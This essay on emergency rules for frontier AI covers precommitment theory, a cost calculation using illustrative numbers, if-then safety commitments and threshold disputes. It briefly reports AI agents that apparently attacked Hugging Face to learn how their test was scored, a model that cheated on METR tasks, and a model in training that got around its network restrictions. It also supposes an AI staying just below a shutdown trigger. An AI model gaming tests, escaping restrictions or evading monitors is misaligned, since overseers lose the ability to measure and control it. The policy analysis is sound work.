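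A decision-maker may also abandon a good plan out of weakness. Sunstein and Ullmann-Margalit treat rules as a remedy, such as a former smoker's rule against having even one cigarette. The political theorist Jon Elster used Ulysses, whose crew tied him to the mast, as the model for such self-binding. In *Ulysses Unbound* (2000) he qualified the comparison with politics, because constitutions often bind people other than those who wrote them.

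In AI, rules made in advance can bind the people who make them or bind others. A developer that pledges to pause binds itself, and the pledge is hard to enforce. Ulysses' crew had orders to ignore him when he asked to be untied, but a developer's staff usually work for the person who wants to abandon the pledge. Stakeholders who write a shut-off rule mostly bind others: the official, the developer, and patients who never took part. This kind of rule is easier to enforce, but the stakeholders owe those people a justification, which Ulysses did not need for binding himself.

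### Deliberation stored in habit

Scarry (2012), in *Thinking in an Emergency*, argues that clear thinking and rapid action are compatible. In her examples, which include cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR), mutual-aid contracts and the Swiss system of fallout shelters, people do much of the thinking beforehand and practise the result until it becomes a habit. According to a review in The Christian Century, the Swiss spent 60 years preparing shelters for the whole population, and individuals rehearse the specific tasks they would carry out in an emergency.

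Sunstein and Ullmann-Margalit give a similar account of routines. If the rule is that schools close in a dangerous snowstorm, the routine specifies which features of the weather report matter, who telephones the radio stations, and in what order the buses leave. This reduces the discretion of whoever is on duty. For the AI official, a routine would settle who telephones the ambulance service and who revokes the access keys.

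Scarry also has a political purpose. She argues in *To paraphrase Dr Johnson* that governments often falsely claim an emergency leaves no time for ordinary deliberation, and that the public lets them. The political theorist Bonnie Honig places her among the writers who think deliberation can cope with moments that seem to call for centralised authority. Another of Scarry's examples, the constitutional brake on going to war, requires deliberation when the crisis comes. She is therefore defending deliberation during a crisis as well as rules made in advance, and an official could not cite her to justify unlimited power to act alone.

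Scarry's examples provide different amounts of evidence that planning ahead works. People perform CPR every day, so doctors can compare outcomes and revise the instructions. The Swiss shelters have never faced the nuclear war they were built for, so they are evidence only that a population can keep up its preparations for decades. A rule for shutting off a frontier model is more like the shelters. Drills would help people carry it out, for instance by revealing that nobody has the ambulance service's night number, but they wouldn't test whether two failed attempts to restrict a model is the right threshold. The Times Higher Education reviewer, who otherwise praised the book highly, thought Scarry neglected the relevant cognitive psychology. If that is right, she also says little about how well habits survive stress.

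### An illustrative calculation

Deliberating on the day may lead to better decisions than following a rule made in advance. MacAskill (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, quotes Robert Kennedy's view that if the American government had been forced to decide within 24 hours during the Cuban missile crisis, it would have taken a quite different course, "filled with far more risks". MacAskill concludes that rapid AI progress will leave too little time for extended deliberation, so people should start designing institutions now. But Kennedy's remark also implies that a quick response can be much worse than a slow one, so a fair comparison should give the rule higher error rates than deliberation.

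The following calculation uses made-up numbers to show how the considerations trade off. It does not estimate the losses from any real emergency.

Suppose that a monitor raises an alarm, and that p is the chance that it is real. If it is real, the system does h of harm per hour until somebody acts, which takes D hours with deliberation and d hours under the rule. There is also a chance m of a miss, in which the forum decides wrongly or the rule's trigger doesn't fire, and the system goes on to cause a further loss L. If the alarm is not real, there is a chance f of a needless stop that costs C. The expected cost of either approach is then:

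p(h × delay + mL) + (1 − p)fC

Writing mD and fD for the error rates under deliberation, and mR and fR for those under the rule, the rule is cheaper if:

p[h(D − d) + (mD − mR)L] > (1 − p)(fR − fD)C

Suppose one alarm in ten is real (p = 0.1), with h = $50 million, L = $20 billion and C = $200 million. The remaining assumptions and the results are below.

| | Deliberation on the day | Rule made in advance |
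|---|---|---|
| Delay | 72 hours | 1 hour |
| Chance of missing a real emergency | 5% | 10% |
| Chance of a needless stop after a false alarm | 10% | 60% |
| Expected cost of delay and misses, per alarm | $460 million | $205 million |
| Expected cost of needless stops, per alarm | $18 million | $108 million |
| Total expected cost, per alarm | $478 million | $313 million |

The left side of the inequality is $255 million and the right side is $90 million, so the rule is better, even though it misses twice as many emergencies and causes six times as many needless stops. Its whole advantage comes from speed. In a real emergency, acting 71 hours sooner prevents $3.55 billion of harm, while the extra misses add $1 billion to the expected loss.

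The result is fairly easy to reverse. Deliberation would do as well as the rule if it finished within about 39 hours instead of 72. Even at 72 hours, it would do as well if the harm were about $27 million an hour instead of $50 million, if fewer than 4 per cent of alarms were real, or if the rule missed about 18 per cent of emergencies. The World Health Organization's committee, which took eight days, would have been far too slow on these numbers. A standing panel that could meet overnight and judge as well as the forum would clearly do better than the rule.

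A single official with discretion might also do better than the rule. If the official took six hours and made no more mistakes than the forum, the expected cost would be $148 million, less than half that of the rule. Speed is therefore no reason to prefer a rule to a good official, but a rule may still be better if the hospitals need to plan, if the official will be tempted to spare them, or if nobody trusts the official with that much power. One tired person at three in the morning would also probably not judge as well as a forum with three days. If the official missed 15 per cent of emergencies instead of 5, the expected cost would rise to $348 million, more than that of the rule.

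### Stopping first and deliberating afterwards

Much of the cost of a needless stop comes from how long it lasts, which a provisional stop can limit. If a quick review cut the cost of a needless stop from $200 million to $50 million, the right side of the inequality would fall from $90 million to $22.5 million, while the left side would stay at $255 million. The rule would then be worth having even if only about one alarm in a hundred were real, compared with about one in 27 before. Stakeholders could therefore set a much more sensitive trigger.

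Sunstein and Ullmann-Margalit give a more general reason to favor this approach. They recommend small, reversible steps when a decision is unlikely to recur and nobody can foresee its effects. They cite experiments by the psychologist Dietrich Dörner, who asked people to solve a simulated region's problems with measures such as drilling wells or improving the care of cattle. Most participants eventually caused a calamity because they overlooked how their measures affected the rest of the system. The successful ones took small, reversible steps.

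But a reversible stop can still do serious harm. Even if the review board switches a model back on after two days, a patient could already have died because an ambulance went the wrong way on the first night. Faster review doesn't prevent harm in the first few hours, so the hospitals' fallback may matter more than the board's speed. Blocking the model's outside connections would be a smaller step than shutting it off, and better if it worked, but in the official's case the engineers have already tried twice to restrict the model and failed.

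The board can also lift a justified stop by mistake. Suppose it does this to one justified stop in twenty, and each mistake brings the full $20 billion loss. On the numbers above, these mistakes would add $90 million to the expected cost of each alarm, while shorter needless stops would save only $81 million, so a careless review could be worse than none. The 72-hour sunset carries the same risk, because if the board deadlocked, the order would lapse and the model would return to service. Stakeholders who fear irreversible harm might prefer a stop that continues until the board votes to lift it, though a deadlock would then leave a mistaken stop in place too.

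### What the calculation leaves out

The calculation uses one figure for missed emergencies, but the rule's performance would vary widely between kinds of emergency. It might catch nearly all the emergencies its drafters imagined and very few others, which is JamesN's complaint. Provisional stops hardly help with this, because adding a quick review only raises the share of emergencies the rule can miss before deliberation becomes the better choice from 18 per cent to about 22 per cent.

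One remedy is to let the official order a provisional stop when the trigger has not fired, while still requiring one when it has. This would bring back discretion, and the temptation to spare the hospitals, but only when the trigger has not fired. It would also produce more needless stops, which a good review could keep short.

The calculation also measures everything in dollars and so leaves out legitimacy. Somebody has to decide how many dollars a patient's death adds to C and how many a stranger's injury adds to h. Stakeholders were supposed to settle that conflict of values, and an economist who chose the numbers alone would be settling it without their permission. Sunstein and Ullmann-Margalit note that people sometimes think it important to take responsibility for a decision even when another procedure would give a better result. They also warn that legislators who leave value judgments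 to "experts" may create problems of legitimacy.

Finally, the error rates are fixed, but in practice people would respond to the rule. A developer might define a "failed attempt" so narrowly that the second one never counts. An attacker who wanted to disable ambulance routing might set off the trigger on purpose. An AI system could work out where the threshold was and stay below it. This is plausible, given that OpenAI's agents apparently attacked Hugging Face to learn how their test was scored.

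This conflicts with Kydland and Prescott's preference for simple, well-known rules. Hospitals can plan around a shut-off only if they know about it, but a published trigger also helps anyone who wants to avoid it or set it off. The authorities could publish what will happen and who may order it, but keep some detection methods secret. Hospitals could still prepare, although outsiders would find it harder to check whether the official had followed the rule.

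## How does an if-then safety commitment work?

The duty official's rule applies when a model does something specific, such as opening connections outside its permissions. AI companies' if-then commitments depend on what a model is capable of doing, so a company should be applying them months before anyone has reason to call an official.

### Where the commitments came from

An if-then safety commitment requires a developer to have protections Y in place if its model has capability X. Holden Karnofsky set out this general form in a September 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. He had helped with the early ideas at METR, the non-profit that later investigated the Hugging Face incident. METR also worked with Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, on the policy Anthropic published in September 2023, which *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*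 (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) identifies as the first frontier safety policy.

Karnofsky presents if-then commitments as a compromise between people who disagree about the future. People who think dangerous capabilities are imminent can expect strong protections soon, while those who doubt that the capabilities will ever appear can expect the company to do little beyond running tests. Stakeholders could use the same approach, because they can agree on what should follow from a capability without agreeing on when it will arrive. They would still have to agree on how much risk justifies the protections.

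Companies made a joint promise of this kind in the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, signed at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. They agreed to set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless reduced, to check how close their models were to those thresholds, and to explain what they would do if a model reached one. In the extreme case, they would not develop or deploy the model at all. Sixteen companies had joined when Karnofsky wrote, and the number later rose to twenty. Twelve companies had published frontier safety policies by December 2025, according to Zhang and colleagues.

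### One commitment in full

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two thresholds, High and Critical, for biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains what Critical means for cyberattacks. Combined and paraphrased, the commitment is:

> If a model, given suitable tools and access, can find unknown security flaws in many well-defended systems and work out how to exploit them without anyone directing each step, then OpenAI must have safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risks during development, even if it never plans to release the model. OpenAI will also not release the model until it has sufficiently minimised the risks of release.

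The parts of this commitment differ from those of the official's rule at almost every point.

| Part | OpenAI's commitment | The official's rule |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The model can find and exploit unknown flaws on its own | The model opens connections outside its permissions |
| Test | Evaluations and other evidence of capability | Two failed attempts to restrict the model |
| Safety margin | Stronger safeguards as a model approaches the threshold | None |
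| Required protection | Safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risks | A halt to every use except listed medical ones |
| Decision-maker | OpenAI, with advice from its internal Safety Advisory Group | The duty official |
| Deadline | By the time the model reaches the threshold | One hour |
| Condition for resuming | OpenAI judges the remaining risk small enough | The order lapses after 72 hours unless a board renews it |

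OpenAI first applied the Critical level in 2026. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported preliminary evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might meet the cyber threshold. On 1 September the company concluded that it did. A company can take two weeks to decide about a model it has not released, particularly if it strengthens its safeguards in the meantime, but the official could not wait that long. The wording may change, since *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that the company was revising the framework.

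### Turning a capability into a test

Karnofsky calls the trigger a tripwire capability. In his main example, a model crosses the tripwire if its advice would give a malicious person a substantial chance of making and releasing a catastrophic chemical or biological weapon. He suggests that "substantial" might mean more than 10 per cent. He imagines someone with a college education and perhaps $50,000 and six months to spend, but no deep expertise.

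A second paper, *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024), sets out criteria for deciding which capabilities warrant a commitment. The capability should pose a plausible threat and have some chance of emerging fairly soon, and its description should help people design tests for it. The protections should be difficult enough to need long preparation, because a company can adopt easy ones as soon as a risk looks possible. The potential damage should be very high even after society has reacted. Karnofsky gives fraud as a counterexample, since banks would probably respond to the first wave of AI-assisted fraud by improving their detection before the losses grew too large.

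His six candidates are advising a novice on weapons, strengthening a state's weapons programme, strengthening a state's cyber operations, finding valuable software flaws much faster, making professional persuasion far cheaper, and automating AI research.

Karnofsky looked for a "nontrivial" likelihood of a catastrophe causing over $100 billion in damage, or a "substantial" likelihood of one causing over $10 billion. He attached no percentages to these words. If they meant 1 per cent and 10 per cent respectively, each threshold would imply an expected loss of at least $1 billion, and somebody would still have to judge whether that justified withholding a useful model.

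A company then needs a way to tell whether a model has the capability. For the weapons example, the ideal experiment would give determined novices basic equipment and the model, ask them to make and release a weapon, and compare their results with those of a group without the model. Nobody can run this experiment safely. Evaluators can get fairly close by setting laboratory tasks of similar difficulty with a harmless organism, but that is slow and expensive. They can also have a human expert play the model's role and advise novices over a chat service, then use the transcripts to write quicker tests of whether a model gives equally good advice. The cheapest and most common method is to ask the model questions about chemistry and biology.

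Simple tests can suggest that a model lacks a dangerous capability, but they can't show that it has one. A model that does badly on biology questions probably can't replace an expert adviser, while a model that does well may or may not be able to. So the tests become less useful as models improve, which is when companies need them most. Karnofsky therefore proposes "limit evals", the hardest tests that anyone could practically run, such as having a model guide an amateur through a safe task as difficult as making a weapon. If a model passed, its developer would have no practical way left to rule out the capability, and Karnofsky thinks the developer should arguably act as if the model had it.

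Even a good test can underestimate or overestimate a model's abilities. A model may do poorly because the testers gave it weak prompts or too few tools, or may do well because it memorised similar problems in training.

### Margins, protections and permission to go on

A safety margin allows for some of these errors. The company acts when tests suggest that a capability is near, without waiting for clear proof that it has arrived. Google DeepMind (2025) applies protections before a model reaches the thresholds in the company's framework. In June 2025, OpenAI also strengthened safeguards and expanded testing as its models approached the High level for biology.

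Deciding how wide the margin should be is much harder. Anthropic's first policy mentioned a sixfold "scaling buffer" meant to leave room for a model's growth. In October 2024 Anthropic acknowledged that it had not designed its tests in one domain to establish this buffer, and that its methods could not predict one with confidence. It had relied on observation and rough predictions instead. At the same time it lengthened the interval between evaluations from three months to six, to avoid rushed testing. This may have made each test better, but it also gave models more time to improve between tests.

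The required protections usually cover both how a model is released and how its weights are stored. In the weapons example, the developer must release the model only in ways that reliably prevent a determined user from getting the dangerous advice. It must also store the weights where a terrorist would be highly unlikely to obtain them. Both are needed, because anyone who steals the weights can undo the training that makes the model refuse dangerous requests. Karnofsky suggests having a team, perhaps from outside the company, try to get around the first protection, and approving it only if they fail. This is a clearer standard than "sufficiently minimize", which leaves OpenAI to decide what is sufficient. Protections can also add computing overhead, which Constantin puts at about 20 per cent for OpenAI's new monitoring.

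Company insiders make most of the decisions. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, which recommends safeguards, consists of the company's own leaders. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) adds that a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee the company's judgments.

These commitments fall due when a capability arrives, so nobody knows the date in advance. Karnofsky recommends that companies forecast when they will reach a threshold and hire people early enough to have the protections ready. If progress is faster than forecast and the protections aren't ready, a company can keep its commitment only by pausing.

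Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* used to be unusually explicit about when the company could proceed with a model. Under version 2.2, Anthropic could deploy or store a model that was far enough below the policy's thresholds. If a model had passed a threshold, Anthropic first had to add the next level of protections and test again to confirm that the model needed nothing stronger. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* says the original policy also committed Anthropic to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place before the next level.

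Version 3.0, from February 2026, dropped the commitment to pause development. Anthropic cited a collective action problem, since a company that pauses alone may only fall behind its rivals. A later revision clarifies that Anthropic may still pause whenever it thinks this appropriate. Kydland and Prescott's argument may explain why this discretion is weaker than a rule. A company may sincerely intend to pause, but once it has an expensive model almost ready for sale, continuing may look better each time it reconsiders.

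Karnofsky expected some trouble of this kind. His primer allows voluntary commitments to include an escape clause for when a less careful developer is close to building a more capable model. The table of contents of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists an appendix on commitments related to competitors. Such a clause may be reasonable, but it makes a company's rule depend on its judgment of another company's progress, which it knows less about than its own.

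OpenAI has moved towards stricter conditions for continuing. Since the Hugging Face incident, it has introduced safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments that a system is safe enough for a given use. A model now needs one safety review to move from research to employee use and another before public release. If the evidence is unclear, the model should therefore stay at its current stage.

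### Who sets the thresholds

Companies have set nearly all of the thresholds themselves. Karnofsky observed in December 2024 that the companies had not explained how they chose the thresholds they published. He did not criticise them for this, because thorough research could have taken years while models kept improving. The Seoul commitments call for "input from trusted actors", including a company's home government "as appropriate", which leaves each company to decide whom to trust and when to consult them.

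Anthropic has revised its thresholds several times. In March 2025 it added one for helping state weapons programmes and split its threshold for AI research into two. It revised its threshold for new chemical and biological weapons in May 2026, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) covers updates to the weapons and research thresholds. Outsiders have had some influence. In April 2026 Anthropic reworded the research threshold after readers pointed out that it was ambiguous. That month it also gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's board, the power to request outside reviews of its risk reports and to approve the reviewers. But reviewers who check whether a model has reached a threshold do not decide where it should be.

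This falls well short of deliberation among stakeholders. Anthropic's readers sent comments, and the company decided what to do with them. OpenAI consults outside experts, but patients whose hospital depends on a model have no part in the process. In August 2025 the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, and Oxford researchers published a survey on thresholds, but no company has to follow it. Karnofsky wanted input from the general public, because deciding which potential catastrophes justify costly protections involves value judgments. That seems right, since biologists can estimate the chance that a novice with a model's help would succeed, but they have no special authority to decide that 10 per cent is too high and 5 per cent acceptable.

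Governments may take over part of the decision. Some already require companies to publish such policies, and OpenAI (2026) explains how the company's practices fit the rules in California and the European Union. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, by Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), proposes principles for further legislation. According to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, public agencies or licensed testers would examine frontier models under these principles, and regulators could block release or even internal training. OpenAI has called on leading developers to agree on shared thresholds and to prove that they have adequate safeguards before crossing each one, so that careful companies do not lose out commercially. These proposals would shift some control over thresholds from each company to regulators, evaluators and other developers, and stakeholders would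 have a say only if regulators gave them one.

### Where China's emergency phases fit

China is a useful comparison because its authorities already group AI incidents with other disasters. Its February 2025 National Emergency Response Plan lists AI security alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases as an area for monitoring and prevention. Chinese law divides emergency response into four phases, and TC260, a national standards committee, applied them to generative AI in September 2025 guidelines.

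Zhang and colleagues compared frontier safety policies with these phases and found that the policies mainly serve the first two. They recommend that Chinese regulators require such policies, but propose additional measures for each phase.

| Phase | What a frontier safety policy contributes | Other measures that Zhang and colleagues propose |
|---|---|---|
| Prevention and preparedness | Thresholds, with protections planned for each | Direct channels between developers and authorities |
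| Monitoring and early warning | Regular tests for dangerous capabilities | Watching for suspicious requests and for rogue copies of a model |
| Response and rescue | Little beyond the protections already planned | Cutting off access to a model or its hardware, and reporting the incident |
| Recovery and reconstruction | Test records that investigators can use | Investigations without blame, revised policies and regular drills |

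They compare their interest in prevention to fire-resistant building codes rather than fire escapes. They also argue that agreeing on thresholds beforehand helps people avoid the chaos of inventing a response during a crisis. This is true of the protections a company has planned, such as better security for model weights, but much less true of an emergency that starts despite them. The model in the official's case might be below every threshold, or above one with all the required protections in place. Either way, the official could not use the developer's capability thresholds to decide whether to spare the hospitals.

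Companies can also write rules for the response phase, as OpenAI has begun to do. After a model in training got around its network restrictions on 20 September 2026, OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days. It has also built a control that can, within 35 seconds of an order, stop its research models from producing further output. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), work also stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model in training has reached the internet. Like the official's, these rules are triggered by an event rather than a capability. They let OpenAI act very quickly on its own systems, but they would not help much once a copy was running on somebody else's servers.

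The Shanghai AI Laboratory, a non-profit, and Concordia AI, a social enterprise, published a voluntary framework in July 2025 that uses two sets of thresholds. Yellow lines are early warnings, and a developer whose model approaches one should add protections and oversight before proceeding. Red lines mark unacceptable risk, and crossing one can lead to limits on further development or release. This builds the safety margin into the thresholds. It may also make disagreement less damaging, since people who can't agree that a model has crossed a red line may still agree that it is past a yellow one, and so accept the added protections and oversight.

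Red lines are still hard to draw under the framework. One is "lowering barriers to acquiring and proliferating harmful biological agents", which doesn't specify how much lower the barriers must be, and even a good textbook lowers them a little. The framework links this line to sets of biology questions such as WMDP-Bio and LAB-Bench. These are cheaper tests, and they can't show by themselves that a model would enable a novice to make a weapon.

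### Can a model be both over and under a threshold?

Vague wording is one reason people can disagree about whether a model has reached a threshold. According to AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI's High threshold for biology could mean helping 0.01 per cent of novices or all of them. A company could fix this by choosing a number, as Karnofsky does with his 10 per cent.

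Numerical thresholds also have problems. METR measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half of the time. In June 2026 its estimates for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol ran from 11.3 hours to more than 270, depending on how it scored the runs in which the model cheated. If a policy required extra protections at 40 hours, roughly a working week, the model would be far below the threshold if cheating counted as failure and far above it if cheating counted as success. Better measurement would not settle this, because the dispute is about what the threshold is for. Cheating does not show that a model can do a week's honest work, but it does show that the model will look for ways around its instructions, which may matter more to somebody worried about loss of control.

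Anthropic has had similar trouble with its threshold for AI research. In February 2026 it determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold then in force, but admitted that ruling this out was becoming harder and required "assessments that are more subjective than we would like". The current threshold concerns AI doubling the pace at which AI capabilities improve. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes two documents that Anthropic issued a day apart in November 2026. In one, the company concluded, with stated uncertainty, that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold. In the other, a filing for investors, Anthropic determined that it had met the threshold, based on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress.

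As Zinner points out, both statements can be true, because one concerns a single model and the other concerns the company. But a rule that applies to models would not yet require any action on Mythos 5.2, while a rule that applies to the company would already be in force.

Outside evaluators can help, but they don't remove the ambiguity. METR reviewed Anthropic's internal data that autumn and concluded that the company was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). It's unclear whether this is the doubling described in the threshold, because an earlier version of the threshold used the progress of 2018 to 2024 as its baseline, and a company can also speed up by hiring people or buying chips. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, wrote that AI was speeding up the company's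 research but that it was hard to say exactly how much. Anthropic also redacted a lot of the report, and McCandlish accepted that this made METR's work harder to check.

The best response to this uncertainty is to decide in advance what to do when nobody can tell whether a model has crossed a threshold. In May 2025 Anthropic could not clearly rule out that Claude Opus 4 had reached a weapons threshold, so it applied the stronger protections as a precaution. It responded to its doubts about the research threshold by promising a sabotage risk report for every future model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, whether or not the model had crossed that threshold. These are presumptions of the kind that Sunstein and Ullmann-Margalit describe, and they let a company act before the question is settled. They also produce more false alarms. That is probably acceptable when the result is better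 security or an extra report, but a presumption in favour of shutting off a model that hospitals already use would need a much stronger defence.

### Triggers that wait for harm

*Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) found that a trigger fires late if it requires confirmed harm. Such a trigger might seem safer because it avoids predicting capabilities and people can agree more easily about confirmed harm. The paper studied criteria for reporting and escalating incidents, including those in European and Californian law, and not developers' capability thresholds. Under the Californian law, for example, the theft of a model's weights counts as a critical incident only if it results in death, injury or damage to property, by which point the thief has had the model for some time.

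The team drew up eight criteria and applied them to ten incidents. The criteria worked well for sudden, severe events with a clear AI cause, such as a state-sponsored cyberattack, but less well for harms that build up. At the peak, the chatbot Grok generated about 6,700 non-consensual sexualised or intimate deepfakes an hour, and no single image would have reached the team's threshold for severe harm. The framework covered the case only because it lets assessors treat incidents with the same root cause as one. Karnofsky concedes a similar limit to if-then commitments, which he thinks suit a few large catastrophes better than harm that accumulates through many small incidents.

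Gomez and colleagues would escalate some events at once, whether or not anyone has confirmed harm. Their list includes stolen weights, help with weapons of mass destruction, and a developer's loss of control over a model. The idea comes from international health rules, which require a country to report any case of smallpox without waiting for an outbreak. They think immediate escalation is justified when there is little time to intervene, inaction is likely to cause severe and irreversible harm, and no single party can see both the danger and the damage. The official's case arguably meets all three conditions. The developer can read its own logs, but it can't see what the model is doing on outside servers or what a shut-off would do to the hospitals.

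Choosing a trigger therefore means trading warning time against certainty. A capability threshold gives the longest warning but relies on disputed tests, while confirmed harm is the firmest evidence but comes last. An event such as an unauthorised connection falls between them on both counts, which makes it the most promising basis for an emergency rule.

### Preparing without agreeing on a threshold

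If-then commitments don't require people to predict when a danger will arrive, but people still have to agree that it has arrived. Disagreement over thresholds can cause the paralysis that the commitment was supposed to prevent. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, warn that disputes over where a threshold lies, or whether a model has crossed it, can block coordinated action, as they have in climate negotiations.

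Mengesha and colleagues suggest that governments should also develop abilities that would be useful in many emergencies. They describe each ability as an action and a target, such as containing a model that is already in use. A planning team imagines a wide range of crises and asks of each ability whether it applies, whether the government could use it in time, whether anything could replace it, how well it would work and what side effects it would have. In one of their examples, an unreleased model copies itself to rented cloud computers. Planners can ask who would detect this, which agency would be in charge, whom it should consult and what legal powers it would need, even if they don't know how likely the scenario is.

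They support their case with Britain's experience of Covid-19. Pandemic influenza topped the government's risk register from 2008 to 2020, but the government did not prepare for a disease that people could spread without symptoms. JamesN similarly complains that nobody can predict the worst shocks. Karnofsky defends if-then commitments by arguing that many different threats call for the same protections, such as strong security for model weights, so preparing for an imagined danger may also help with an unforeseen one.

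The evidence for the method so far comes from a small pilot, in which the team rated only 13 of 65 abilities, each at most twice. The team considers the results tentative. It judged that governments could not use most of the abilities in time without preparing them first. In some loss-of-control scenarios, as many as 12 of the 13 had no substitute, so a single gap could defeat the whole response. Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under almost every way of setting priorities. The exception was a rule that counted only measures capable of stopping a crisis. Under that rule, containing a model in use ranked first, meeting the standard in 32 per cent of scenarios, while mobilising institutions met it in 4 per cent.

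If those rankings hold up, a government could start preparing before anyone agreed on a threshold or on how much risk to accept. Stakeholders could also take part, since a nurse who knows nothing about AI evaluations can explain how long an operating theatre can run on paper schedules. But the rankings depend on value judgments, such as whether to allow measures that endanger third parties, and those judgments would bring back the conflict between the hospitals' patients and strangers elsewhere.

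Preparation also does not settle when to act. Mengesha and colleagues offer their method as a supplement to existing plans, and they want governments to revisit their priorities whenever conditions cross "pre-agreed signposts", which are also thresholds. A dispute over a signpost is less dangerous than one over a threshold for emergency action, because a signpost only triggers a review. But a government that had prepared everything else would still have to decide when the official may shut off the model.

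## Have AI developers acted as their commitments said?

A rule agreed in advance saves time in an emergency only if people follow it when that is inconvenient. Anthropic and OpenAI wrote their rules when the thresholds still seemed distant, and since 2025 their models have begun to reach those thresholds. In each of the eight cases in the table, the company that had made the commitment also judged whether it applied. The last column separates what a published text already called for from what the company decided at the time.

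| Case | Published condition | When it was met | What the company did | Who decided | Rule or judgment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | Stronger protections, unless tests put the model far enough below the threshold | May 2025 | Released the model with the protections | Anthropic | Rule |
| Responsible Scaling Policy 3.0 | A pause if adequate protections are not ready | Anthropic never announced that it was | Dropped the promise in February 2026 | Anthropic | Judgment |
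| Anthropic's halts | None that required a halt | Incidents made public on 30 July and 4 August 2026 | Halted outside cyber tests, and some training for several weeks | Anthropic | Judgment |
| OpenAI's summer pause | A review if safeguards seem to be failing | 20 July 2026 | Shut down a training service that day, and paused some training for two weeks | OpenAI | Judgment |
| Astra possibly Critical | Extra safeguards for a model forecast to reach Critical | 6 August 2026 | Announced a pause the next day for Astra work that fell short of new security requirements | OpenAI's chief executive or a delegate, under its framework | Mostly rule |
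| Astra designated Critical | No further development until OpenAI has specified Critical safeguards, and no release until they are sufficient | 1 September 2026 | Began the rollout two days later | OpenAI's chief executive or a delegate, under its framework | Rule, as OpenAI read it |
| OpenAI's September pause | A pause if staff cannot show within 30 minutes that an alarm is false | 20 September 2026 | Stopped the training run, then halted similar work for 11 days | OpenAI | Rule for the run, judgment for the rest |
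| GPT-6.1 Astra | No published pass mark for staying within its authority | By 28 September 2026 | Cancelled the October release | OpenAI | Judgment |

Anthropic applied its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections to Claude Opus 4 as a precaution, which is the clearest case of a company following its own rule. But the rule still let Anthropic release the model, so the case is weaker evidence that a company would follow a rule that kept a finished product off the market.

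### Why Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause

The promise to pause would have been a harder test, but Anthropic dropped it in version 3.0. Its reason was that a company pausing alone may only fall behind. That concern is serious, because if a less careful company took the lead during the pause, everybody could be less safe.

But Anthropic already had rivals when it made the promise in September 2023. People at the company seem to have changed their expectations of everyone else since then. Karnofsky, who now works at Anthropic, thinks the political will to slow AI down as far as safety requires has fallen well short of what he and others hoped. He now finds some of the original hopes behind policies like Anthropic's untenable, though he does not consider the matter settled. If governments had turned the companies' promises into law, every developer would have had to pause on the same terms,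 and none would have fallen behind its rivals by keeping its promise.

Karnofsky thinks the campaign for an immediate pause has won even less support, and that a global pause in 2023 would have lost useful safety research while hardly reducing the risk of catastrophe. He still credits if-then commitments with getting developers to test for dangerous capabilities and add protections to match, and he sees the same approach in parts of California's law and the European Union's code of practice.

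Critics answer that a company is not bound by a rule it can rewrite. A promise to pause matters only when pausing is expensive. If the company can delete the promise at that point, it will pause only when it would have paused anyway. The promise then does nothing except reassure other people, who may have relied on it. Some critics complain that safety researchers spent years on capability tests and company policies when they could have pressed for liability laws or limits on new data centres. They also doubt that anyone has worked out how to make a capability test trigger a law.

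The critics seem right that the promise did not bind Anthropic. Still, a company should be able to revise its policy, since it would otherwise be stuck with thresholds it set before it knew much about the danger. Anthropic also announced the change, which is better than breaking the promise silently. But a company can revise its policy either to correct a mistake or to avoid a burden, and outsiders can't easily tell which it is doing.

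OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets conditions in advance for lowering the company's safeguards when a rival releases an equally dangerous model without comparable protections. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened, publicly admit that it is adjusting its safeguards, and judge that the change will not meaningfully raise the overall risk. It must also keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. Outsiders can at least check whether OpenAI made the public admission. But OpenAI's leadership can also change these conditions after a review by the company's internal Safety Advisory Group.

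### Astra and the text of OpenAI's framework

On the night of 6 August 2026, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out that Astra, then unreleased, had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). The company paused internal work on Astra that did not meet new security requirements, such as isolated test environments and tighter limits on network access. It also began monitoring Astra wherever the model acted as an agent. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) described the slowdown as required by OpenAI's framework. The framework probably helped OpenAI act within a day, because nobody had to argue about whether a possible Critical model called for extra safeguards.

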